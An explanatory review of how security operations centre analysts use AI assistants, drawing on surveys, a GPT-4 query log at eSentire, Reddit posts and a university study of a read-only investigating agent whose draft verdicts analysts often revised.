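# AI assistants in security operations centres: how analysts work with them and what stands in the way

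## What does a security analyst do, and where does an AI assistant fit in?

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. Most of its work arrives as alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some activity matches a suspicious pattern. Since 2023, SOC analysts have had AI assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The early assistants answered questions, while newer ones search the organisation's records themselves and draft a report for the analyst. How much either kind can help depends on how analysts spend their time, and they spend much of it on alerts that turn out to be harmless.

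SOC teams are small. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), the yearly survey by the security training company SANS Institute, describes a baseline SOC of ten full-time staff. Of the centres surveyed, 79% run around the clock. Ten people working forty-hour weeks can keep two or three people on shift at a time.

### From alert to closed ticket

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) includes a real alert from the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers worked as analysts during 14 months of fieldwork. At 14:01 UTC on 6 July 2026, a sensor recorded a machine on the university network connecting to a web address that began with four common words joined by hyphens. A detection rule flags that pattern because Cloudflare tunnels use it. These tunnels let outsiders reach a machine that is otherwise inaccessible from the public internet. Many people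 use them for ordinary reasons, but the alert also names BlueAlpha, a hacking group that uses them to send commands to computers it has broken into. Six minutes later the alert had a case number. It ended with a request to confirm that the traffic was legitimate.

A junior analyst, known as Tier 1, usually now opens a ticket, the record that will hold the alert, the evidence and the decision. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour: Tier 1 does triage, the first check that separates harmless alerts from those that need investigation; Tier 2 investigates incidents; Tier 3 does forensics and looks for attackers who have set off no alert. *Ask Me Anything* (2017), an early proposal for a chat interface for security staff, describes Tier 1 analysts as having little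 or no authority to act against a suspected attack, so they pass it to a higher tier. At the university, most of them were students working 10 to 20 hours a week.

For a typical alert there, the analyst first looks up the outside address on reputation services such as VirusTotal, which show whether anyone has reported it as malicious. The analyst then turns to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from across the organisation, and searches around the time of the alert to find which internal address communicated with the suspicious one. Because the network assigns addresses temporarily, the analyst has to check another system to learn which device held that address at that minute, and then a registration portal to learn whose device it is. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before, but the systems are not connected and have separate logins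 and query languages. Banstola and colleagues observed that analysts spend much of a shift copying values by hand between systems and waiting for results, and little of it deciding whether an alert is a real intrusion.

That judgment, called the verdict, is benign, uncertain or malicious. To reach a verdict on the tunnel alert, the analyst has to know that students on this network run their own devices and set up tunnels all the time, because no lookup settles it. The same connection from a payroll server would deserve a much harder look. This kind of knowledge is often missing from the tools. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed an analyst whose team had chased a huge and unfamiliar surge of network diagnostic traffic. The networking team, at the next desks, had no idea what it was. A new security tool turned out to be producing it, and nobody had told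 the SOC.

The analyst then writes the report, attaches screenshots of the lookups and closes the ticket, or escalates it. Three of the university's analysts estimated that an ordinary ticket takes 8 to 20 minutes by hand, and one of them said an unfamiliar ticket could take up to an hour. They were working from memory, because no system there recorded when an analyst began a manual ticket.

If the verdict is malicious, the team moves on to response. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes this phase as containing the threat, removing the attacker and restoring the affected systems. The team can use endpoint detection and response (EDR), which is software on laptops and servers that watches for suspicious behaviour and helps the team respond on the machine itself. It can also use security orchestration, automation and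 response (SOAR), which carries out prepared sequences of steps called playbooks. Endpoint alerts are also a common trigger for response, named by 86% of respondents in SANS's 2026 survey, while 78% named SIEM alerts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*.

### Why most alerts are false

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector fills the queue with false alarms. Suppose a network produces 10,000 events, 10 of which are attacks, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It will flag about 10 attacks and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless events, so only about 9% of its alerts will be real attacks.

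In general, if *p* is the share of events that are attacks, *r* the share of attacks the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless events it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are real = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Because *p* is tiny, lowering *f* helps far more than catching more attacks. A perfect catch rate would raise the share of flags that are real attacks only from 9% to 9.1%, but cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about half. If the 10,000 events included one attack instead of ten, only about 1% of the original detector's flags would be right. Ndichu and colleagues credit Stefan Axelsson with formalising this problem for intrusion detection as the base-rate fallacy, in which people hear "99% accurate" and forget to ask how common attacks are.

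A false positive is a harmless event judged malicious. Alahmadi and colleagues heard of a shop that set off an alarm every time it sold a "drop table", presumably a fold-down table. The phrase is also a database command that attackers try to insert into websites. A false negative is an attack judged harmless, as when an analyst takes a thief's failed logins for those of an employee who has forgotten a password. Precision is the share of "malicious" verdicts that are right, which is 9% for the detector above. Recall is the share of real attacks caught, which is 99% for the same detector.

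Analysts use "false positive" loosely. The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one lead analyst's description of the alarms at one company, and the researchers conclude that most such alarms are what another interviewee called benign triggers. In a benign trigger, the rule works as its writer intended, but the activity it detects has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule that detects an outdated version of Java is correct every time it fires, but it is useless to a company that has decided to keep that version. The tunnel alert is also a benign trigger.

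Yang, Chen and colleagues give the best measurement of the mix in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. They analysed 115.6 million network alerts logged between 2018 and 2022 by the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The tools there produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and the SOC had nine members. About 0.01% of alerts were connected to a successful attack. About 49% were benign triggers, and at least 27% were failed attacks, which are hardly false alarms, although they require no recovery work. The centre keeps parts of its network open to outside researchers, so its traffic is noisier than a bank's would be. From 2020 a router also handled some of the alerts automatically, so nobody was reading 100,000 a day.

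Four of the eleven successful attacks in the period covered by the same logs could not be detected from the network alerts, so a team can have more alerts than it can handle and still miss attacks.

Rule-writers tend to flag too much rather than make the rules stricter, because a needless investigation takes minutes, while a missed attack can lead to the loss of customer records. Commercial pressure has the same effect. Analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they pass on doubtful alarms to be safe, because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines.

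### Alert fatigue

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) defines alert fatigue roughly as the decline in analysts' attention and consistency under many alerts, frequent false alarms and time pressure. Ndichu and colleagues turn it into three quantities a SOC could track: the share of alerts left undecided, the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge malicious, and the drop in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift. They consider fatigue to have set in when any of these passes a limit the SOC has chosen. The third would be the most informative, but the evidence they cite for it is self-reported by analysts and practitioners.

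The usual cautionary example is the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target. A $1.6 million malware detector raised an alarm, and the company's SOC in Bangalore escalated it to the security team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The detector could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have doubted the alarm, which is plausible.

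Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey that the research firm ViB carried out for a vendor of AI tools, gives a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organisation and a mean close to 1,000. A few very large organisations account for the gap, which is a reason to distrust averages in this field. A 2026 Ponemon Institute study found an average of 4,330 alerts a day, with seven staff to handle them and 37% investigated. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) notes that Crogl, another seller of AI for SOCs, commissioned that study. Its figures imply about 230 investigations per person per day, or two minutes each in an eight-hour shift, whereas Prophet Security's respondents put a thorough investigation at a median of about 45 minutes. Either most of what the Ponemon study counts as investigation must be very brief, or software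 must do a good part of it. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), also sponsored by a vendor, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 analysts, so a SOC of ordinary size cannot read every alert.

### Machine learning before language models

Vendors were selling machine-learning tools as an answer to this well before 2023. These tools learn patterns from past data, while older detectors follow rules that people write. Analysts were unenthusiastic, and only two of the 20 practitioners in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey used them. In the researchers' separate interviews with 21 people from seven SOCs, one objection was that no body existed to certify a model for government networks, and another was that the organisation had no historical data to train one on. A lead analyst sensibly expected even more false alarms, because a tool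 that learns what is normal will struggle with people, who do not do the same thing every day.

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between November 2021 and September 2022 for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* and found much more use: 14 had used or designed machine-learning tools for security. The difference is probably partly due to recruitment, since the study admitted only people with experience of tools that classify events as malicious or benign. Seven of the 18 were managers and only two were analysts by job title. Participants valued machine learning for detecting subtle patterns that no one could write a rule for, but made the familiar complaint about false positives, which they regarded as its overwhelming drawback. They wanted it to run beside hand-written rules. They would discard a tool that raised too many false alarms but tolerate one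 that missed attacks, because they expected another tool to catch them. One manager wanted a person to be "the final button pusher".

These interviews describe classifiers, which return a label or a score and often little else. They are dated, and poor evidence about assistants that can explain their reasons in fluent prose, whether or not those reasons are right. However, AI and machine learning remained at the bottom of the satisfaction list in Crowley's 2025 survey, by which time the category also included chatbots.

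### Three forms of assistant

The simplest assistant is a chatbot in another browser tab. It has only the information the analyst types or pastes into it. It can explain an obscure command, suggest a search or tidy up a paragraph, but it cannot query the SIEM or look up whose laptop triggered the alert. The analyst has to copy its answers into other tools and make every decision. If the chatbot is a public service, the analyst may also send internal addresses and usernames outside the organisation.

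*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these general-purpose models from assistants built into a security product, such as Microsoft Security Copilot. A built-in assistant can use the product's records, so the analyst can ask about an open incident without copying anything across. Typically it summarises the incident, turns a plain-language question into a search and proposes next steps. It has no access to systems outside the product unless someone connects them, and a university's own register of device owners is likely to be left out. As with a general-purpose model, the analyst decides whether to follow its suggestions.

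An agent chooses and runs its own steps. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate alerts, gives them access to the SIEM, EDR, identity records, the email gateway and threat intelligence, along with tools for data leaks and cloud security. In one set-up, the model writes down what it knows and what it still needs, calls one or more tools, reads the results and repeats the loop until it has enough for a report. The Companion, the assistant that Banstola and colleagues built for the university, uses the same loop to make the chain of lookups that a Tier 1 analyst would make. All its tools are read-only, so it cannot close a ticket or disable an account, and a bad run wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the university's systems. The builders chose to have the analyst read the draft and decide, but an agent with wider permissions could close alerts on its own.

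Nobody has a good count of how many SOCs use each form. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which had 444 respondents, found that 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools and 36% had made them part of a defined workflow, but the question did not separate language models from older classifiers. Infosecurity Magazine reports from the same survey that 38% use vendors' tools as they come, 31% customise them and 20% build their own.

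The more of an investigation an assistant does, the less of it the analyst sees first-hand. This can lead to over-reliance, which means accepting an assistant's output when checking it would have shown it to be wrong. Experiments often call this automation bias. For example, an analyst might close a login alert because the assistant's draft says "usual location", when the sign-in log shows a second login from another country a minute later. Over-reliance is one reason the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed now worry less about false alarms and more about missed attacks. Calibrated trust means relying on an assistant as much as its accuracy on the task at hand warrants. An analyst might file the assistant's drafts on routine port scans after a quick look, because they have nearly always been right, but redo the lookups on tunnel alerts, where the drafts have been less reliable.

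## What do analysts ask an AI assistant to do?

Analysts mostly ask it to explain a command or tidy up their writing, and they seldom ask whether something is an attack. The best evidence is a log of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts typed into OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks from centres in Ireland and Canada. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed the log in *LLMs in the SOC*, as part of a project with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Unlike a survey, the log doesn't depend on analysts remembering what they asked.

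### The trial at eSentire

eSentire announced the trial on its internal Slack, and analysts who joined could use the chatbot for any work task or ignore it. More than half of the 45 (24) were Tier 1 analysts. Three were interns, and everyone else had three to five years of experience, so the log is one of the few sources on people who already knew the job.

The assistant was a browser chatbot with no access to the internet or to eSentire's own systems, and it had no extra training in security. Company policy let analysts paste in public information and non-sensitive internal information, but nothing protected by law or contract. An analyst could therefore ask what a suspicious command did, but presumably could not paste in a customer's full login history.

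To find out what the analysts wanted, three researchers gave each query three labels. One recorded its wording with the specifics removed, such as "what does [x] do". Another recorded its subject, for example a command or a file, and the last recorded the task behind it. The researchers labelled 20 queries together and 310 separately, then checked how far they agreed using Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. If *P* is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

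kappa = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. They scored 0.90 for wording, 0.82 for subject and 0.79 for task, which is good for work of this kind. They then split the remaining queries between them, checked one another's labels and merged similar labels into themes, with some help from clustering software.

The researchers did not grade GPT-4's answers. eSentire had removed identifying details from them, which made it hard to judge what an analyst had needed to know.

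### Commands, prose and code

Three themes account for nearly two-thirds of the queries.

| Task | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining, analysing or writing commands | 948 | 31% |
| Writing and editing text | 676 | 22% |
| Code, scripts and search patterns | 341 | 11% |
| Explaining tools, software and systems | 163 | 5% |
| Greetings, thanks and questions about the model | 156 | 5% |
| Files and malware | 153 | 5% |
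| Attacks and threat intelligence | 141 | 5% |
| Writing or understanding log searches | 120 | 4% |
| Analysing alerts and logs | 34 | 1% |

A command is a line of text that tells a computer to do something, and attackers use many of the same commands as administrators. *Collaborative Intelligence* (Lochner and Keplinger, 2025), a separate analysis of chatbot use at eSentire, reproduces a command that an operator asked GPT-4 to explain. It starts PowerShell, a command tool built into Windows, bypasses the usual restrictions on scripts, and checks whether the machine's firewall is on. Lochner and Keplinger think the operator could probably have worked this out unaided and was saving time. That is plausible for such a short command, but others are long or deliberately scrambled, and for those the chatbot may have supplied knowledge the analyst lacked.

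Analysts often made blunt requests about text, such as "Make this better", which appeared 68 times. Some then asked for the result to be shorter or to sound better. They used these requests to polish incident descriptions, alert summaries and emails to customers. eSentire's analysts write for paying clients, so a team that serves only its own organisation might need less of this help. With code, analysts asked what a script did or asked for a regular expression, which is a formula for finding text that fits a pattern, such as every internet address in a log.

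Some queries had little to do with security. Analysts worked on what looked like CVs and performance reviews, and five queries were about word counts in films. Singh and colleagues still matched 93% of queries to at least one item in the NICE Framework, an American catalogue of cybersecurity tasks, knowledge and skills. The catalogue is so broad that drafting an email counts as effective communication, so the figure is a poor measure of how much security work the chatbot supported.

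SOC analysts spend their shifts on alerts and logs, so it is surprising that only 34 queries in ten months asked GPT-4 to analyse them (last row of the table). The trial's restrictions are the most likely reason. Analysts took a fragment from an investigation, asked GPT-4 to explain it, and went back to their other tools.

Most exchanges were short. About 41% of queries stood alone, and the rest formed 532 conversations, of which 75% had only two or three queries. If each stand-alone query counts as an exchange, about 93% of exchanges ended within three queries. In half of the two-query conversations, the second query came within two minutes of the first. A few analysts worked through longer problems, such as debugging a script or investigating possible ransomware. The longest conversation had 37 queries over 12 days.

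### Heavy users, light users and those who stopped

Some analysts used the chatbot far more than others. Singh and colleagues counted 34 light users, 10 moderate users and one person who sent about 600 queries, nearly a fifth of the total. The main themes stayed in the same order when the researchers left out this analyst, or the ten most active, so the results do not simply reflect one person's habits. Individuals still differed a good deal in what they used the chatbot for. One of the busier analysts used it almost entirely for editing, while two others used it mainly for code.

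Use grew during the trial, from fewer than 10 queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 in early 2024. Four analysts used the chatbot in May 2023. Even in February 2024, the busiest month, only 25 of the 45 did. The researchers acknowledge that some of the early interest may have been curiosity about a new tool.

Thirteen light users were active for only a month or two. Nine of them showed no sign of frustration in their queries and may simply have no longer needed the chatbot. Three stopped around the time something went wrong: one kept asking which version of the model was answering, one received two wrong answers in a row, and one had a request refused. The last analyst left after asking several questions about commands, with no obvious failure. But in a group of six who stayed for four to eight months, two ran into apparent mistakes and kept using the chatbot.

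These explanations are guesses from the log, since nobody interviewed the analysts. An analyst who moved to a different job within the company would look much the same in the log as one who had given up on the chatbot.

### Why so few asked for a verdict

About 4% of the queries asked for a judgment, such as "is it malicious". The share was 3% among queries about commands, and only seven analysts made such requests. Singh and colleagues infer that most analysts want evidence and context and prefer to make the decision themselves. They recommend that assistants show evidence first in investigations and leave out labels such as "malicious". In its announcement of the results, CSIRO (2025) presents this inferred preference as a finding.

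This reading may be right, but the log is not enough to establish it, because GPT-4 lacked the information to give reliable verdicts. The firewall command, for example, might be run by an administrator doing routine maintenance or by an intruder trying to learn what defences a machine has. To tell which, an analyst needs to know who ran it, on which machine and what happened next. GPT-4 had none of this information, and policy probably barred the analyst from supplying much of it. An experienced analyst would know that asking it for a verdict was pointless, even if they might accept one from a better-informed assistant.

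Of the 61 queries analysts sent about email, 13 (21%) were labelled as requests for a threat assessment of an email rule. Only 25 of the 948 queries about commands (under 3%) were labelled as requests for a threat assessment of a command. An email rule is often suspicious by itself, since intruders who take over a mailbox like to add rules that forward or delete messages. Analysts seem to have asked for judgments more readily when the text they gave the model was enough to support one. The numbers are small, though, and a few people could have produced the difference.

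The count also excludes judgments that analysts received without asking for them. When they asked what a command did, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour, described the risks and suggested what to do next, so an analyst who wanted an opinion could get one by typing "explain this".

Some commands are clearly malicious on their own, such as one that downloads a hidden program and switches off the antivirus software. Analysts could paste in these commands whole, yet they still almost always asked for an explanation. This is consistent with a preference for understanding over instruction, but equally consistent with a habit of typing the shortest possible question.

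A better test would be to give analysts an assistant with access to the logs and watch what they ask for. This would be difficult because agents such as the one Banstola and colleagues built put a verdict in the draft whether or not anyone requests it. Researchers would have to look at what analysts do with the verdict.

The eSentire study also cannot show whether the chatbot helped, because it measured neither the accuracy of the analysts' decisions nor the time they took. A CSIRO researcher said in the announcement that this kind of collaboration "frees up time for higher-value tasks", which is a reasonable hope, but the trial did not test it.

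### A second analysis from the same company

Lochner and Keplinger's results are not independent support for the eSentire study. Their data also come from 45 eSentire operators using GPT-4 through the same gateway, and Lochner co-wrote both papers. The datasets almost certainly overlap, although Lochner and Keplinger count 3,787 messages. They also state that their data cover ten months, but the dates they give (October 2023 to February 2024) span five.

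They used a different method, starting with BERTopic, a program that turns each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups messages whose numbers are close. It produced 90 topics, which they combined into six clusters. The largest cluster, mainly requests to analyse commands, held 1,044 messages. Their headline claim that understanding complex strings of text made up about 40% of use is based on the 2,588 messages that the program placed in a cluster. As a share of all 3,787 messages, it is 28%.

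They then had GPT-4 sort the messages. It read them in batches of about 100, proposed 12 categories for each batch, reduced the resulting 456 categories to 20, and assigned every message to one of these or to "other". Command-line work made up 29% of messages, close to the 31% that Singh and colleagues found by hand, so the share hardly depends on whether people or GPT-4 do the sorting. It might differ at another company, and Ndichu and colleagues fairly describe the eSentire evidence as "pre-replication".

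### What practitioners say on Reddit

Evidence from outside eSentire is broader but much less direct. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 892 posts written between December 2022 and September 2025 on three Reddit cybersecurity forums, nearly all of them from r/cybersecurity. The researchers could not verify who the posters were, and people who discuss AI on Reddit are probably keener on new technology than most analysts.

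Nath and colleagues found that triage and incident response were mentioned most often, in 43% of the 325 posts that mentioned a use, followed by scripts and log searches (27%) and reports (26%). Among posts about uses that people had already adopted, scripts and searches led with 28%, followed by reports with 26%, while triage and response fell to 18%. Many of the people discussing triage were evaluating specialised products or considering doing so, whereas those already using a model more often used a general-purpose one such as ChatGPT.

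Writing and code are prominent among the adopted uses, as they are in the eSentire log, and both are easy for the analyst to control and check. Explaining commands is much less prominent than in the log. Only 20 posts described using a model to explain something difficult, such as an obscure command or a vague error message. The method probably accounts for much of this gap, since few people would write a forum post about asking what a command does, while eSentire's gateway recorded every such question.

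Reddit posts suggest another reason analysts rarely ask for verdicts: they may doubt the answers. Of 58 opinions on the reliability of these tools, 55 were negative, as were 41 of 47 on their ability to work without supervision. Posters complained of confident wrong conclusions and of invented evidence to support them. Most of those who used a model in investigations described it as a companion that correlates data or suggests explanations while they make the decision. If analysts keep the decision partly because the tools are unreliable, they could become more willing to delegate it as the tools improve.

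Some practitioners already let automated systems make some decisions. One described a team whose model assesses noisy, low-impact alerts and passes only the unusual ones to a person. In five posts, people reported handing whole classes of routine work to automated systems. One of the five, a self-described chief information security officer, had a system that could isolate machines and disable suspicious accounts. Such cases are rare in the sample, but they are hard to reconcile with a general preference for getting evidence from an assistant rather than verdicts.

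Yong Wong, Luo and colleagues interviewed 28 cybersecurity professionals in 26 organisations for *The Impact of Emerging AI Practices on the Cybersecurity Workforce* (2026). Banstola and colleagues summarise the findings of this study and the Reddit study as substantial use of language models alongside worries about reliability, checking, data leaks and a lack of guidance from employers. The interview project seems to have grown out of Yong Wong, Luo and Mazurek's *Perceptions, Barriers, and Integration of LLMs Across the Cybersecurity Workforce*, a study of how professionals see these models and use them day to day. The interviewees come from across the cybersecurity workforce, so their answers bear on SOC analysts less directly than the eSentire log does, but they show that the mixture of regular use and caution extends well beyond one company.

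### How much depends on a 2023 chatbot

AI use has grown considerably since the trial. In the Reddit study, 27% of posts about adoption reported active use in the year to September 2024, and 58% did in the following year. *The best defense against AI attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) cites a SANS survey of 536 IT and security professionals in which 78% said they actively use AI in their security strategy, up from half the year before. These figures cover many kinds of tool and provide little information about what analysts ask for during a shift.

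The findings about writing and code have held up best, since Reddit posters at many employers described the same uses in 2025, with newer models. Use was also uneven in a very different setting, Banstola and colleagues' university, where three of the six analysts who tried the agent closed 100 of the 108 tickets for which the researchers report times. There is less evidence outside eSentire that commands feature so prominently in analysts' requests, though analysts still have to read commands and nothing in the later work contradicts the finding.

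Other results depend more on the tool. An analyst who left after two wrong answers from GPT-4 might have stayed with a more accurate model. Exchanges were understandably short when analysts had to copy text into another window for every question, and they included almost no alerts or logs because analysts could not share them. An agent that fetches its own records removes both constraints.

The 4% figure for verdict requests is the result that most needs replicating, because designers could use it to justify hiding verdicts from analysts who would benefit from them. CSIRO announced in August 2025 that the next phase would draw on two years of eSentire data and compare the logs with analysts' accounts of their experience. If analysts asked for verdicts more often as the model improved or gained access to more information, the low figure would be due more to the 2023 chatbot than to a settled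 preference among analysts.

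## What happened when researchers built assistants inside working centres?

Banstola and colleagues gave their agent at the university access to the SOC's own records, which eSentire's chatbot had lacked. For each ticket, they saved both the agent's draft and the report the analyst filed. Analysts reused at least some of the agent's text on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%.

Two of the researchers, both doctoral students, trained as Tier 1 analysts and worked regular shifts during the 14 months. They joined a team of 10 to 20 students, two full-time analysts and two managers. Based on their field notes, they decided to automate gathering evidence and drafting reports, and to leave the decision to the analyst. They first used the agent, which they called the Companion, on their own tickets. For the last four months they opened it to colleagues whom the managers considered experienced,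 meaning those with at least six months in a job that students hold for one or two years. They chose experienced colleagues because they would be less likely to miss the agent's mistakes.

These colleagues could use the agent or ignore it. Its tools could read records but change nothing, and it ran on a computer inside the SOC, so internal addresses and people's names never left the university. For most of the period it used GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small model that anyone can download.

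### One investigation, step by step

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, trace an early version of the agent through a real alert from 19 November 2025. A detection rule had matched traffic from the university to an outside address with a backdoor called SteamCleanup. A backdoor is a program that lets an intruder control a machine from elsewhere, and this one supposedly takes its commands from the domain rt-guard.com. The agent worked as follows:

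1. It searched Splunk, one of the SOC's log systems, and found the traffic between the two addresses.
2. It looked up the domain and the outside address on VirusTotal. Of 95 security engines, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the address.
3. The alert gave the university address that outsiders see, so the agent searched a second log system, Microsoft Sentinel, for the internal address behind it.
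4. It checked which device held that internal address at the time, and found the device's name and hardware identifier.
5. It looked up the device in the university's directory, which listed a Windows machine and its owner.
6. It wrote a report concluding that an intruder had probably compromised the machine. The report recommended isolating the machine and blocking the domain and the outside address.

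In steps 3 to 5, the agent made the chain of lookups that analysts otherwise make by hand, and it made them in the right order. But none of the lookups checked the machine itself for the backdoor, so the evidence supports the agent's conclusion only as a strong suspicion.

On another ticket, the agent was wrong at first. A rule had flagged a web request as a possible attempt to inject a database command. The agent relied on the rule and on VirusTotal's results, called the request malicious and recommended isolating the machine. One of the researchers then told it to read the request itself, which was for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name. The agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive. An analyst who followed its first recommendation could have taken a web server offline.

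### How much of each draft analysts kept

Six analysts ran 108 tickets through the agent between 29 April and 31 July 2026. Three of them closed 42, 39 and 19 tickets, and the other three closed eight between them. The two embedded researchers compared each of the agent's drafts with the filed report. Analysts used all of the draft text on 35 tickets and part of it on 63, and wrote their own report on 10. They kept the recommended action on 74 tickets, or 69%.

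That last figure is inflated because drafts that called an alert benign recommended no action, which left the analyst nothing to remove. On the other 70 tickets, analysts kept the recommendation only 36 times, about half. In two of the 34 cases where they removed it, someone had already taken the action.

Banstola and colleagues also calculated a draft-reuse score, a measure of how similar the wording of the two texts was. It comes from RapidFuzz, a software library for comparing texts. The function compares the sets of different words in each text, ignoring their order, and returns 100% if one text contains every word of the other, however much else the longer text contains. If *s* is the combined length of the words the texts share, and *d* is the length of the words that appear in only one of them (taking whichever text has less of this), the score is at least

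2*s* / (2*s* + *d*).

If the two texts share 900 characters' worth of words and the analyst has deleted another 90 from the draft, the score is at least 1,800/1,890, or 95%, even if the analyst has added a page of new text.

A report written from scratch still scores about 50% because it covers the same incident as the draft and so names the same addresses, machines and detection rule. The shared words need to make up only a third of one text's vocabulary for the formula to give a score of 50%. The ten reports that analysts wrote themselves had a median score of 51%, so a score near 50% means little or no reuse.

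The median score across all tickets was 96.7% and the mean was 85.5%. Analysts tended to either keep a draft almost whole or replace most of it, with 59 tickets scoring at least 95% and 28 scoring below 75%. But the score is a poor measure of whether analysts agreed with the agent, because changing "malicious" to "benign" reverses the verdict while altering only one word. Reports from which analysts had removed the recommendation still had a median score of 94.2%.

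### Which verdicts analysts changed

The published counts are enough to work out what happened to each kind of verdict.

| Agent's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, and 34 of the changes made the alert less serious. They never overturned a benign verdict.

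The researchers judged only one of the seven reversals from malicious to benign to be a clear mistake by the agent. In that case, a Windows machine had contacted a harmless service that reports a visitor's internet address. The rule flagged this because some password-stealing malware uses such services, and the alert included a link to a VirusTotal page about one example. In its draft, the agent named that malware as if it had been found on the machine, although it also noted that a search of the machine's activity had found nothing.

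The other six were matters of judgment. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked suspicious traffic from a large cloud provider. The agent labelled the traffic malicious, and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Both labels are defensible, because a scale of benign, uncertain and malicious has no category for a failed attack.

The study's main limitation is that nobody independently checked the verdicts. Analysts read the agent's draft before they decided, so their agreement is weak evidence that it was right. If the agent called a real attack benign and the analyst accepted this, the ticket would count as a success for the text, the verdict and the recommendation. All 38 benign verdicts may have been correct, but the data would look the same if two or three were not. Readers also cannot calculate the agent's recall from these records. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge the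 problem and suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets. The sample is also skewed, because analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and may have avoided those they expected it to handle badly.

### Screenshots and the analysts' own instructions

At first, analysts hardly used the agent. They usually attached screenshots from VirusTotal, the SIEM and other sources to their reports, but the agent gave the same results as text. The text was accurate, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then made the agent open the page behind each lookup and attach a screenshot of it to the draft.

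Banstola and colleagues conclude that adoption depends on verifiability, meaning how easily an analyst can confirm an output without redoing the work. Their model could produce only text, so although it could make up a sentence about a VirusTotal result, it could not fake an image of the page. An analyst who saw the image could therefore tell at a glance that the lookup had happened.

The first ticket with screenshots dates from 28 May. The median reuse score rose from 50.0% before the change to 96.7% after it, and the mean from 66.0% to 86.1%. The agent handled 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four.

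But only three tickets predate the screenshots. Given their mean and median, two of them must have scored about 50% and the third almost 100%. If one of the two low scores had been high, the "before" median would have been close to 100% and the improvement would have disappeared. Analysts were also getting used to the agent, the researchers were on hand to help, and both the model and its instructions changed during the study, any of which could also have increased use.

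Analysts kept at least some of the images on 95 of the 105 later tickets, which is better evidence. Together with their earlier refusal to accept plain text, this makes a good case that screenshots mattered at this SOC. Analysts also added their own images on 51 of the 108 tickets, so the agent's evidence often didn't include everything they wanted.

A screenshot confirms the result of a lookup, but not that the lookup was relevant. For the password-stealing malware, the agent looked up on VirusTotal the example from the alert's reference link. A genuine screenshot of that page would have made a false claim look better supported.

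The other change the researchers link to adoption involved the system prompt, the standing instructions that set which sources the agent checks, in what order, when it stops and how it lays out the report. Analysts could write and save their own versions, and in July the researchers added a revised default with a new layout.

| Instructions | Tickets | Median reuse | Mean reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
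| Original default | 38 | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Revised default | 15 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Written by an analyst | 55 | 98.2% | 91.1% |

This comparison covers more tickets, but it does not prove cause either, because analysts chose which instructions to use. Those who wrote their own probably already liked the agent, and they may have used them on familiar kinds of alert. The revised default changed only the layout of the report, not the investigation, yet reuse was far higher than under the original. If that difference is real, the reuse score depends a good deal on whether the draft looks like a report the analyst would have written. Banstola and colleagues also claim that analysts who shape the agent become more comfortable trusting it. That may be true, but a drop in edits is not enough to show it.

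Analysts seldom corrected the agent in conversation. They sent follow-up messages on only 17 tickets, most often to ask for raw evidence or a different format. Otherwise they waited for the draft and then decided whether to use it.

### What the agent did not know about the university

Of the 26 alerts that analysts moved from uncertain to benign, 15 were for Cloudflare tunnels, like the alert of 6 July. The analysts knew from working there that most tunnels on this network are harmless, but none of the agent's tools could look that up.

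Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming*, call this tacit knowledge, a term they take from Polanyi for what people know but have not yet put into words. Some of it is easy to write down once somebody notices it is missing. One analyst at the university told the agent that everything ending in the university's domain was harmless, and a line about student tunnels could likewise go into the system prompt.

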